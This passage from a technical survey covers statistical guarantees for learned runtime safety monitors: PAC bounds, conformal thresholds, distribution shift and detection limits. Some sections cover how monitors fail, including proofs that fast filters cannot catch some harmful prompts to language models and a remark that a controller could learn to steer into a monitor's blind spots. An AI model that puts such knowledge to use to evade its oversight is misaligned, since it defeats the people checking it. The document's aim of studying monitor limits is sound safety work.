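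Intervals with a stated confidence would close the gap. Suilen and colleagues also tested intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. At 99% confidence, an observed frequency of 4 out of 20 gives an interval from almost 0 to 0.56, much wider than [0.17, 0.43]. The monitor is cautious if every interval contains the true probability, so the permitted chance of error has to be divided among the intervals, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the smaller evade system, which has 3,878 transitions, would need about 2,700 visits to every state for a margin of 0.05 on each probability at an overall confidence of 99%. With such intervals, the monitor would be cautious with 99% confidence, but it would raise more false alarms until it had that much data.

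Such intervals are valid only if the system's probabilities stay fixed during learning, because they assume that all samples come from the same distribution. The update rule of Suilen and colleagues can adapt to a change if engineers cap the strength, which limits how much old data can outweigh new data. In their tests, the rule recovered after they swapped the transition probabilities partway through. For a fleet whose surroundings change with the seasons, this may be more useful than a guarantee about last year's data, but the monitor is not provably cautious while it adapts.

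No kind of interval helps if the list of states leaves out a variable that affects the danger. Suppose a robot has two equally common modes, one that leads to a collision 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, and the learner can't distinguish them. The observed frequency approaches 0.5, and after 10,000 visits the interval around it is less than a thousandth wide, so it contains neither 0.1 nor 0.9. An ideal monitor that can tell the mode from earlier readings estimates the risk at 0.9 in the dangerous mode, while the learned monitor stays near 0.5. This may be why the coarse version of snakes and ladders underestimated the risk.

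The refinement would not detect the problem. It stops when the gap between the lowest and the highest risk is small, and the gap shrinks as the number of samples grows, whether or not the states are right. In this example, even the average prediction would look correct, because half of all visits end in a collision. Engineers would have to compare predicted and actual collisions separately for different earlier readings, using runs that were not used for learning.

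## What testing can establish about a learned monitor

Testing a monitor on fresh runs requires no model of the system and no list of its states, because the test only compares the monitor's verdicts with what happened. It can give reliable estimates of how often the monitor is wrong if the runs are independent, come from the conditions of actual use, and played no part in building the monitor. Engineers who refine a monitor on counterexamples can easily end up testing it on runs they used to build it, and a change of season can make the test conditions differ from those of actual use.

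### A fixed monitor and independent runs

Suppose engineers test a finished monitor on 500 unsafe runs and it raises the alarm in time in all of them. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰.

For a miss rate of 1%, that probability is 0.7%, so the engineers would have been very lucky to see no misses. For 0.6%, it is just under 5%. They can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.6%. The confidence refers to the test, which a monitor with a higher miss rate would pass less than 5% of the time. The bound is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of unsafe runs without a miss.

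Showing a miss rate of at most 0.1% requires 2,995 unsafe runs. If only 0.5% of runs are unsafe, as in the table in the first section, the engineers need about 600,000 runs to collect that many, or 5,000 hours of runs at 30 seconds each. The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because nearly all of those runs are safe.

One miss in the 500 runs raises the bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%. The monitor in the first section missed 2 of 50 unsafe windows, a measured rate of 4%, but the true rate could be as high as 12% at the same confidence.

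If the engineers want to estimate a rate to within a margin *m* in either direction, they can use Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the wider intervals for the Markov monitors. It requires

ln(2/δ) / (2*m*²)

runs, where δ is the permitted chance of error. For a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 185 runs, which matches the smallest figure for ProbGuard's driving scenarios. A margin of 0.01 takes 18,445.

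These numbers count independent runs. A car that drifts towards a wall for ten seconds produces many unsafe windows, but if the monitor misses the first, it will probably miss the next. So 3,000 unsafe windows from 100 runs provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 unsafe runs.

Each kind of run must also occur in the test about as often as in use. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error by weighting each input by its probability in operation, and note that the result equals a measure in the safety standard IEC 61508, the probability of failing on a random demand. For the miss rate, only the mix of unsafe runs matters, so engineers can discard safe runs to save time, but they can't fill the test with whatever unsafe runs are easiest to find. If a search produces 3,000 failures at the runway intersection, the test establishes the miss rate for the intersection but not for skid marks.

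In commercial aviation, real flights could not provide nearly enough data for such a test. The advanced controller from the first section fails once in 1,000 hours, so the monitor can miss at most one failure in a million to meet the target of one in a billion hours. Showing that takes three million unsafe runs without a miss, or three billion flight hours if the failures have to occur naturally.

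### How much data it takes to learn a monitor

A finished monitor can be tested the same way however complicated it is, but the amount of data needed to learn one depends on its complexity. The usual framework for studying this is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learning method meets the PAC standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the monitor it produces is wrong on at most a share ε of new cases. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ, the chance that the training data were unrepresentative.

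The simplest monitor to analyse is a table that lists a verdict for each of *N* combinations of inputs. There are 2^*N* such tables. Suppose one of them is right in every case, and the learner picks any table that agrees with all *m* training samples. A table that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases agrees with all the samples with probability at most

(1 − ε)^*m* ≤ e^(−ε*m*).

The probability that any of the bad tables survives is therefore at most 2^*N* e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ gives a sufficient number of samples:

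*m* = (*N* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The coarse version of the TaxiNet inputs has 3,072 combinations without the skid-mark flag and 6,144 with it. For an error of 1% at 99% confidence, the formula gives about 213,000 samples without the flag and 426,000 with it. Adding one yes-or-no feature doubles the samples needed because the learner has to find a verdict for every old combination twice, once for each value of the feature. Reading the flag at ten time steps would raise the number of samples to 218 million.

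Torfah and colleagues had only 500 simulations, and they learned decision trees instead of tables. A tree applies the same verdict to many combinations, so there are far fewer trees to choose from. The coarse inputs allow 31 threshold tests, such as "later than 2 pm" or "on skid marks". A tree that asks three questions before each verdict contains seven tests and eight verdicts, which gives at most 31⁷ × 2⁸ trees, or about seven trillion. That is tiny compared with 2⁶¹⁴⁴. Replacing *N* ln 2 in the formula with the logarithm of this number gives

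(7 ln 31 + 8 ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.01 ≈ 3,400 samples.

Without the flag there are 30 possible tests, and the number of samples required falls by only 23. Adding a feature to a small tree therefore barely increases the data needed. Using a small tree reduces the data requirement, but this assumes that some small tree gives the right verdicts. If danger depends on a complicated combination of inputs, no amount of data will make a tree with seven tests accurate.

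The formula also assumes that identical inputs always have the same label, which was false for TaxiNet before the skid-mark flag was added. Without this assumption, the learner can only look for the table with the fewest errors, and has to estimate each table's error rate. For 3,072 combinations, estimating all the error rates to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 10.7 million samples by Hoeffding's inequality. The table with the lowest estimated error rate is then at most two percentage points worse than the best one. A missing feature therefore causes errors that no table can remove, and increases the number of samples needed to find the best available monitor.

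A monitor may also meet the 1% error standard while missing every failure. At a base rate of 0.5%, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of only 0.5%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% by bounding the total error, ε has to be 1% of 0.5%, or 0.005%. The small tree then needs about 680,000 samples, and the table with 6,144 combinations needs about 85 million.

These formulas give upper limits on the data needed in the worst case, and a learner often does well with less. Engineers with a separate test set don't need to rely on them, because they can measure the finished monitor directly. The formulas are more useful in planning, since they show which design decisions will require a lot of data.

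### Why refinement uses up the test set

Suppose a monitor misses 5 of 500 unsafe test runs. The engineers add those five runs to the training data, retrain the monitor and repeat the test. The new monitor catches all 500, but it may have improved only on those five runs, so its miss rate on other runs could still be 1%. Catching all 500 would normally support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 0.6%. The repeated test doesn't support that claim, because the calculation assumes that the test runs had no influence on the monitor.

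Merely choosing among monitors has a milder form of the same effect. Suppose a refinement loop produces 50 monitors, one per round, each with a true miss rate of 1%. When tested on 300 unsafe runs, each monitor has a 5% chance of missing none. If their results were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one monitor missed none, and the engineers would choose that one.

This second problem is easy to correct if none of the 50 monitors was trained on the test runs. The engineers divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the monitors, which leaves 0.1% for each. They then need about 690 unsafe runs instead of 300, and the bound of 1% holds for whichever monitor passes. No such correction works for a monitor trained on the test runs, because training could have produced any of an enormous number of monitors, depending on what the runs contained.

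A refinement loop therefore needs fresh runs in every round. It needs a few more each time, because every round is another chance for a bad monitor to pass by luck. With 299 fresh runs per round, a monitor with a 1% error rate would have a 5% chance of passing any given round, and the chance that at least one of ten such monitors would pass is about 40%.

In the 1980s, Dana Angluin worked out a schedule that keeps the total risk fixed. Her learners propose a hypothesis and receive a counterexample if it is wrong, much like the refinement loop, and she showed that random tests can replace an all-knowing source of counterexamples. In round *i*, the program draws

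(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2) / ε

fresh samples and stops if it finds no error. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε passes round *i* with probability at most δ/2^*i*. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … never exceeds δ, however many rounds there are.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, round 1 takes 369 samples, and each later round takes about 69 more than the one before. Round 10 takes 993, and all ten rounds together take about 6,800. Round 50, the last in a loop as long as Cluitmans's, would take 3,766. After each test, the samples can be added to the training data for the next monitor.

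For ε to limit the miss rate, only unsafe runs can count as samples. If 0.5% of runs are unsafe, round 10 then takes nearly 200,000 runs. The engineers also have to draw runs from the same distribution in every round, so the monitor should record its alarms without intervening.

Torfah and colleagues suggest a PAC criterion as one way for a loop to decide when to accept a monitor. Angluin's version accepts a monitor only if it makes no errors on a batch of samples. If missing inputs make even the ideal monitor wrong in 2% of cases, that monitor has less than one chance in a thousand of passing a batch of 369 samples, and the loop will probably run until somebody stops it. A less strict rule would allow a few errors per batch and use larger batches.

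Torfah and colleagues also warn that *active* learners, which choose their own simulations, usually need less data but have weaker statistical guarantees. As with VerifAI's concentrated search, the runs they choose are a poor sample of the conditions the system will meet. The simplest arrangement is to let the learner choose its training runs but draw the test runs at random.

### Calibrating an alarm threshold

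Many monitors compute a risk score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold from a small number of unsafe examples and gives a guarantee about misses. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a driver warning system and a robot that picks up objects.

Suppose the engineers have 99 unsafe examples that were not used in training. They set the monitor to raise an alarm whenever the score is at or above the lowest score among the 99. If the next unsafe case is of the same kind, it is as likely as any of the others to have the lowest score of the 100. The monitor misses it only if it has the lowest score, so the probability of a miss is at most 1%. If the threshold is the fifth-lowest score instead, the probability of a miss is at most 5%, and the monitor raises fewer false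 alarms.

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it is valid even for a useless score, but calibration can then control the miss rate only by making the monitor raise an alarm almost every time. Luo and colleagues showed this with the robot. With a target miss rate of 5% and a neural network's predicted success probability as the score, the monitor missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the monitor raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of the successful grasps.

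Having too few unsafe examples also leads to a high false-alarm rate. Luo and colleagues prove that if a method uses only the order of the scores, has *T* unsafe examples and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + *T*)ε. With 50 unsafe examples and a guaranteed miss rate of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate is at least about 95%.

The driver-warning experiment used an existing program to predict the movements of other cars, and scored each situation by how close another car was predicted to come. In one collection of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, 50 to 70 unsafe examples were enough to keep the miss rate within its bound, with false alarms generally well below 1%. These results are averages over 100 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets. Random division makes the two sets similar, so the experiment confirms the mathematics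 but does not test whether a warning system calibrated in Boston would work in another city.

#### What "on average" means

The 1% in the example is an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the engineers might have collected. They have only one set, which may give a threshold that is too high. The probability that the resulting monitor has a true miss rate above *x* is

(1 − *x*)⁹⁹,

if no two scores are equal. For *x* = 1%, this is 37%, and for *x* = 3% it is 5%. With 99 examples, the engineers can therefore promise 1% on average or 3% with 95% confidence.

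Luo and colleagues present the method as needing much less data than a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, for which the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε². The zero-miss test from the beginning of this section is a closer comparison. The table gives the minimum number of unsafe examples that each approach needs.

| Miss rate to be shown | Conformal, on average | No misses, 95% confidence | Hoeffding, 95% confidence |
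|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

Conformal calibration needs a third as much data as the zero-miss test because its guarantee is weaker. Its main advantage is that engineers can use the same data to choose the threshold and to establish the guarantee for it.

The average miss rate may be all that an individual driver needs to know. Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will hardly ever be in more than one collision, so it matters little to them whether the warning system's failures are clustered. Clustering matters more to a company with a large fleet, because one unusual evening could cause many misses at once even though each car's risk is low.

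### When new cases differ from the old ones

The step "as likely to have the lowest score as any of the others" depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration examples and the new case were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent cases from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. The condition is somewhat weaker than independence because it has to hold only between the calibration examples and each new case separately. Two moments from tomorrow's drive may closely resemble each other, as long as each on its own could have been one of the calibration examples. *Learn then Bet*, the monitor for coding agents, depends on the same condition.

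This guarantee may not hold when conditions change, which is called *distribution shift*. Suppose the engineers collect their 99 examples in clear weather. In fog, the program that predicts other cars' movements fails to detect some cars, so the risk scores are too low and 20% of dangerous situations fall below the threshold. The miss rate in fog is then 20% instead of 1%. If a tenth of all dangerous situations occur in fog, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Collecting more examples in clear weather will not reveal the problem. The zero-miss test and the PAC bounds have the same limitation, because they also assume that past and future cases come from the same distribution.

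Including fog in the calibration data restores the overall miss rate but does not ensure the same rate in fog. The overall rate can be 1% even if the monitor misses 10% of dangerous situations in fog and none elsewhere, provided fog accounts for a tenth of the dangerous situations. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees for particular conditions, such as rain, to future work. Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each condition, but they need enough unsafe examples from each.

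Luo and colleagues think a shift is manageable because recalibrating the monitor takes about 50 new unsafe examples. That is true in a simulator, but on the road each example is a dangerous situation that has already occurred. At a base rate of 0.5%, collecting 50 takes about 10,000 runs.

Because unsafe examples are scarce, developers often calibrate monitors on successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The method sets a threshold for each moment of a run so that at most a chosen share of successful runs triggers an alarm. This bounds the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. The paper acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately when the robot gets a task absent from the calibration data, and describes accepting this as standard practice in the field.

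Robust conformal prediction adds a safety margin for shifts up to a stated size. The technique works only if that size is small and known in advance. In every setting of the driving simulations described below, the measured shift was larger than the technique could allow for.

### Thresholds that adjust during operation

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that needs no assumption about the data in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each step, the program checks whether its last prediction was wrong and adjusts the error rate it tolerates:

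α_(*t*+1) = α_*t* + γ(α − *e_t*).

Here α is the target error rate, α_*t* is the rate currently tolerated, γ is the size of the adjustment, and *e_t* is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers the tolerated rate by 0.0045 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.0005, so nine correct predictions offset one error.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety monitor on this rule. A neural network predicts a simulated car's next five positions. From these, the monitor computes robustness, the amount by which the car's distance from any obstacle will exceed the required minimum. It raises an alarm if the robustness is smaller than a margin based on past prediction errors. For the rule, an error is a prediction that overestimates robustness by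 more than the margin. Errors lower α_*t*, which widens the margin.

After *T* steps, the average error rate exceeds the target by at most

(α + γ) / (γ*T*) = 21/*T*

if the tolerated rate starts at the target. After 10,000 steps, the average is at most 10.2%, whatever the weather or the other drivers do. After 200 steps, the maximum length of a run in one of the two case studies, it may still be 20.5%.

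The long-run average permits clusters of errors. In the worst case, when the tolerated error rate α_*t* is 0.1, the monitor can make 23 errors in a row before α_*t* falls below zero and it starts raising an alarm at every step. After 200 correct predictions, α_*t* has risen to 0.2, and the monitor can make 45 errors in a row. A long quiet drive therefore makes the monitor less likely to raise an alarm. At ten steps a second, 45 errors last 4.5 seconds, which is long enough for a crash.

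The guaranteed error rate is also an average over all times, including when the car is nowhere near an obstacle. If 0.5% of windows are unsafe and the monitor may be wrong in 10% of windows, it can miss every unsafe window and still meet its target. Lin and colleagues report average error rates within the proven bounds, but when they removed 5 of the 21 beams from the car's distance sensor, the adaptive monitor caught only 56% of the coming violations, the same as ordinary conformal prediction.

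Lin and colleagues fixed most of this by saving the sequences on which the network predicted poorly and training additional networks on them. The monitor then caught 94% of the violations, but the share of its alarms that were justified fell from 92% to 76%. The improvement again came from refinement after failures, and the conformal guarantee did not contribute to it.

The adaptive rule also requires the true outcome after each prediction. The simulation gave the monitor the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, which a camera on a real road can only estimate. The monitor's own interventions would also hide some outcomes, as they do in a refinement loop.

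#### Healthy averages during a fault

An adaptive method can conceal the shift it compensates for. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested one on a language-model system that returns a set of likely answers from ten options. During a harmful shift that roughly quadrupled the miss rate of a fixed threshold, the adaptive method omitted the right answer only about 10% of the time, but it did so by returning sets that averaged between 8.5 and 8.9 options. Anyone who watched only the miss rate would have seen little change. Engineers can detect such a shift by also tracking the size of the sets, or the number of alarms for a safety monitor, and by running a fixed threshold alongside for comparison.

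A monitor's long-run alarm rate does not show whether a fault is present if the monitor adjusts its threshold to keep that rate constant, as some monitors do when nobody can check their alarms. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) analyses a threshold that rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each quiet step, so that 10% of readings trigger an alarm in the long run. A sudden fault that shifts the readings by 4 standard deviations causes a total of 80 extra alarms before the threshold adjusts to the shift. The alarm rate then returns to 10%, although the fault is still present.

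A slow fault is harder to detect than a sudden one. In Atarmla's simulation, a fault that grew gradually to 8 standard deviations never raised the alarm rate above 14%, while a sudden fault of 4 standard deviations raised it to 26%.

Atarmla also proves that no detector can reliably detect a fault that develops at up to 2*v* if it must keep its false-alarm rate low during any harmless drift up to a speed *v*. If the fault pushes the readings up at 2*v* while a harmless drift pulls them down at *v*, the readings rise at *v*, exactly as they would in a harmless drift with no fault. This is a worst-case result, so a monitor may still do well if such coincidences are rare.

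#### Coverage at a particular moment

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also by Gibbs and Candès, gives bounds that cover shorter periods and do not require knowing the size of the shift in advance. Deriving a bound for a particular moment from these requires assuming that the error probability changes smoothly with the threshold.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that a strict long-run average can even do harm when nothing has changed. A perfectly calibrated monitor with an error probability of 10% makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 steps on average, but chance alone causes a standard deviation of

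√(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30 errors.

The rule with γ = 0.005 permits at most 21 errors above the target. To stay within that limit, a program has to be too cautious after a run of bad luck and too lenient after a good one. With a constant γ, the probability of an error at a given moment keeps fluctuating, however much data the program has processed.

Gui and colleagues prove that if the permitted gap between the average and the target shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*, a method can stay within it on any data and still be about as accurate on unchanging data as ordinary conformal prediction. Tighter limits necessarily reduce accuracy. Their method uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the average would otherwise leave its permitted range. This is a better compromise than a constant γ, but under a shift it still guarantees only an average over all steps and does not bound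 misses.

### Guarantees for regions of the input space

A single miss rate for all conditions may conceal a region where the monitor is poor. Bensalem and colleagues propose a guarantee on two levels for monitors that use boxes around a network's activations, with some boxes for correct predictions and others for wrong ones. At the first level, the engineers bound the error inside each box *b*:

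P(error in *b* ≤ ε_*b*) > 1 − δ_*b*.

The second-level guarantee bounds the share of future inputs that the monitor wrongly judges to be inside or outside the confirmed boxes. An input outside all of these boxes has no first-level guarantee, so the monitor can't confidently classify it.

The formula for a fixed monitor gives the number of inputs needed for the first level. If 299 fresh inputs fall in a box and all are handled correctly, the box's error rate is at most 1% at 95% confidence. To bound the error in 100 boxes at once, the engineers have to divide the 5% chance of being wrong among them. They then need about 760 inputs per box, or 76,000 in total, and many more if inputs rarely fall in some boxes. The inputs must be fresh because the engineers drew each box around predictions of one kind, and testing on those same predictions would underestimate its error.

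Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two levels to future work. A crude combination is possible if the second-level bound limits how many inputs fall outside the boxes. Suppose the error inside the boxes is at most 1%, at most 5% of inputs fall outside them, and each statement holds with 95% confidence. Counting every input outside the boxes as an error gives a total error of at most 6%, with 90% confidence. If the monitor raises an alarm on every input outside the boxes, those alarms reduce availability on at most 5% of inputs, and the network's undetected errors stay at or below 1%.

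Bensalem and colleagues consider such an average sufficient if the network's failures are unrelated to those of other components. If the failures are related, for example because fog can blind the camera and make the road slippery at the same time, they recommend a guarantee for each individual input. That requires analyzing how the network responds near the input, which no number of successful test runs can replace.

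## Results that limit any learned monitor

Some limits on learned monitors are mathematical, so better training does not remove them. But each limit depends on assumptions, and several no longer apply if the learner has labelled failures, prior knowledge about what can go wrong, or access to the network's internals.

### Conditions too rare to appear in the data

Suppose a network fails under a condition that occurs in one run out of 1,000. The probability that 500 random runs all miss it is

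(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Engineers who collect 500 runs, as Torfah and colleagues did, will therefore have no example of the failure about 61% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one example, they need 2,995 runs. A separate test set of 500 runs may not reveal the gap, since both sets will contain no example 37% of the time.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, proves that no learner can make up for such a gap from the data alone. The paper is about language models that write simulators for planning programs, but the argument also applies to monitors. If two monitors differ only under the unseen condition, where one raises an alarm and the other does not, any score based on their verdicts in the sampled runs is the same for both. Only prior knowledge can favour the right one, such as an engineer's knowledge that skid marks can hide a centreline.

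In one of the experiments, a cart could earn a large reward beyond a wall that random runs seldom reached. Whenever a sample contained no contact with the wall, the language model wrote a simulator without a wall, which passed the test on that sample. The planning program then drove the cart into the real wall and kept it there. The error was rare in random runs but always occurred in use, because the planner steered the cart to the place where the simulator was wrong. A controller trained to avoid a monitor's alarms could find the failures that the monitor misses in the same way.

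Examples of the rare condition aren't always enough to recover the rule. When the samples included contacts with a wall or a similar barrier, one family of language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When a two-dimensional patch replaced the barrier, none of 156 attempts recovered the patch's shape, although a simple curve fit did so on the most informative samples.

Most systems have many rare conditions. If there are 100, each with a probability of one in 1,000 and no two occurring together, 500 random runs leave about 61 unseen. The next run has a 6% chance of containing an unseen condition. Engineers can estimate this chance with a method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the number of runs. In this example, about 30 conditions occur exactly once, and 30/500 is also 6%.

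### Why a search that finds nothing proves little

If a directed search like VerifAI's raises the chance of meeting the condition from 0.1% to 1% per run, the probability of missing it in 500 runs falls from 61% to 0.7%. In general, as Aguilar Martín notes, the probability of missing it is

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r_N*),

where *r_i* is the chance that run *i* contains the condition, given that all earlier runs missed it. The engineers don't know these chances. If the search varies only the weather and the aircraft's position, every *r_i* for skid marks may be zero, and the search will find nothing however long it runs.

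Software testers have studied this problem in *greybox fuzzing*, a search that generates inputs for a program and keeps altering those that reach new parts of its code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and Liyanage, 2021) shows that estimates designed for random testing are far too optimistic for this kind of search. For example, a search might need 9,000 tests to get near a fault, after which each test has a 1% chance of triggering it. Because the first 9,000 tests found nothing, including them in the estimate makes the next test seem much less likely to trigger the fault than it is.

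*STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like a biologist's search for new species, found that this bias is large at the start of a search and shrinks as discoveries slow down. Böhme and Liyanage also developed estimators that correct for it. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define the remaining risk, when testing has found no bugs, as the probability that the next test input triggers one. Even a correct estimate of that probability doesn't give the risk on the next drive or flight, which is what matters for a monitor.

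Engineers can check a search by planting known failures in the simulator. If the search finds 19 out of 20 and no others, that is some evidence that there are no similar failures, but little evidence about kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

### Unfamiliar data without assumptions

A novelty detector needs no examples of failures to flag unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a learner that sees only familiar data can succeed at this, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and its extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if, given enough data, the learner's error gets as close as desired to that of the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar data are. No learner achieves this if the unfamiliar data can be anything.

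One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar images and all unfamiliar images are foggy. If 1% of the images in use are unfamiliar, then 9.9% of all images are familiar and foggy, so the detector makes the fewest errors by accepting foggy images. If half of the images in use are unfamiliar, only 5% of all images are familiar and foggy, so the detector should reject foggy images. The training data are the same in both cases, so no learner can choose correctly in both.

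Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. Suppose a single number describes each image, and the training images have the values 3, 5 and 8. An image with the value 6.5 may be familiar, or it may belong to unfamiliar data that lie in a gap between the familiar values. More examples make the gaps smaller but never close them all. Fang and colleagues prove that if the only assumption is that the two kinds of data don't overlap, ordinary neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is little help in practice, because there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of even 28 by 28 pixels, a number with 1,889 digits.

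*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the impossibility to detectors of every kind, even when the learner can choose how much data to collect. It also identifies assumptions under which detection works. If unfamiliar data always lie more than a known distance τ from familiar data, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. With τ = 1 and the examples 3, 5 and 8, it accepts values from 2 to 6 and from 7 to 9. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as new examples fill the gaps. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of data don't overlap and the probability density of either kind varies smoothly enough.

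When the familiar data have a limited range, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, but that may be more than anyone could collect. If the activations of 40 neurons fill a box whose sides are ten times τ, covering the box takes at least 5⁴⁰ examples, or about 10²⁸. Real activations usually fill far less of the box, which is one reason detectors work better in tests than the theory suggests.

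The distance assumption is plausible for digits and clothing, the pair used in several of the tests on recorded images. Nobody can check it for objects on a road that haven't been recorded yet. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. Their theorems don't apply to a monitor trained on both safe runs and labelled failures, at least for the kinds of failure in its training data.

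### Learning from correct examples alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, show how much difference labelled errors can make. A *hallucination* is a fluent but false statement by a language model. In their setting, the detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It also has a list of possible worlds, each specifying which statements are true, but doesn't know which one is real. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always answers correctly whether the model produces any false statements.

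Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can learn from true statements alone only if it could also use them to work out which possible world is the real one. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that very few collections of possible worlds allow this.

To see the difficulty, let whole numbers stand for statements. Either all of them are true, or only those up to an unknown limit, and the model produces every number. The detector sees 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, followed by nothing but repeats. The limit may be 1,000, so the detector must eventually declare that the model hallucinates. Then 1,001 appears, the list goes on to 2,000, and the repeats begin again. If there is no limit, a list of this kind makes the detector wrong again and again, without end. (Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, the multiples of an unknown number, but that case is solvable, because the smallest number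 on the list eventually gives the answer away.)

Detection becomes possible for every list of worlds when the detector receives labelled errors. Until the detector receives a statement that is labelled false and that the model would produce, it assumes that the model does not hallucinate. In the example, the label "false" on 1,001 is enough to decide whether the model hallucinates.

The same reasoning explains why counterexamples are valuable for refining a monitor. A single missed failure can show that a monitor accepts too much, which safe runs can never show because such a monitor correctly accepts all of them.

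This setting is far from practice, however. The detector judges the model as a whole, while a runtime monitor must judge individual answers or runs. The detector may also take any amount of time, and it gives no sign of whether its current verdict is final. The positive result also requires every statement to eventually get a correct label, but human labels can be wrong, as Gurram found. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can work with wrong labels.

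The impossibility result is equally limited, because it concerns detectors that must eventually stop making mistakes. It does not rule out a monitor that learns from safe runs and catches most failures. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying the easier goal of detecting whether the share of hallucinations exceeds a threshold.

### Too little computation to judge

A monitor may have all the information it needs but too little computing time to use it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that block harmful requests to a language model. It proves that, for some models, no significantly faster filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the model has enough time to work out the request in such a prompt and the filter does not. The filter may observe how the model answers during its own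 training, but it does not have full access to the model's weights when in use.

The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These problems are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, and no method solves them much faster. Cryptographers have good candidates but have not proved that any of them is secure.

Ball and colleagues also show, under the same assumption, that for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can recognise the model's harmful answers, even with more computing time than the model. This matters when harm is hard to judge, as in their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The result does not limit a monitor that only has to check whether an aircraft is more than 2.5 metres from the centreline.

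The theorems of Ball and colleagues concern what can exist. They rule out a general proof that fast external filters protect every model, but they do not show that any model now in use has this weakness, and they do not rule out a filter with a low miss rate on ordinary traffic. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but note that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them.

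The theorem about prompts does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still need the untrusted model if they had such a filter, and how developers would ensure the filter was safe. The theorem also does not cover monitors that read the model's internals, such as the linear probes used by Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to the internals can't guarantee safety, but this does not prove that filters with access can.

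### What a change to the system invalidates

Evidence about a monitor applies to the system it was tested with. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) examined what happens when the controller improves while the monitor stays the same. A neural network drove a simulated car, and a monitor without machine learning detected obstacles with a laser and applied the brakes. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through the same 2,400 scenarios. The table compares the second version with the fifth. Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

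| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version drove better than the second on its own, but with the monitor it crashed more often than the second did in all four kinds of traffic. An engineer who assumed unchanged coverage would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

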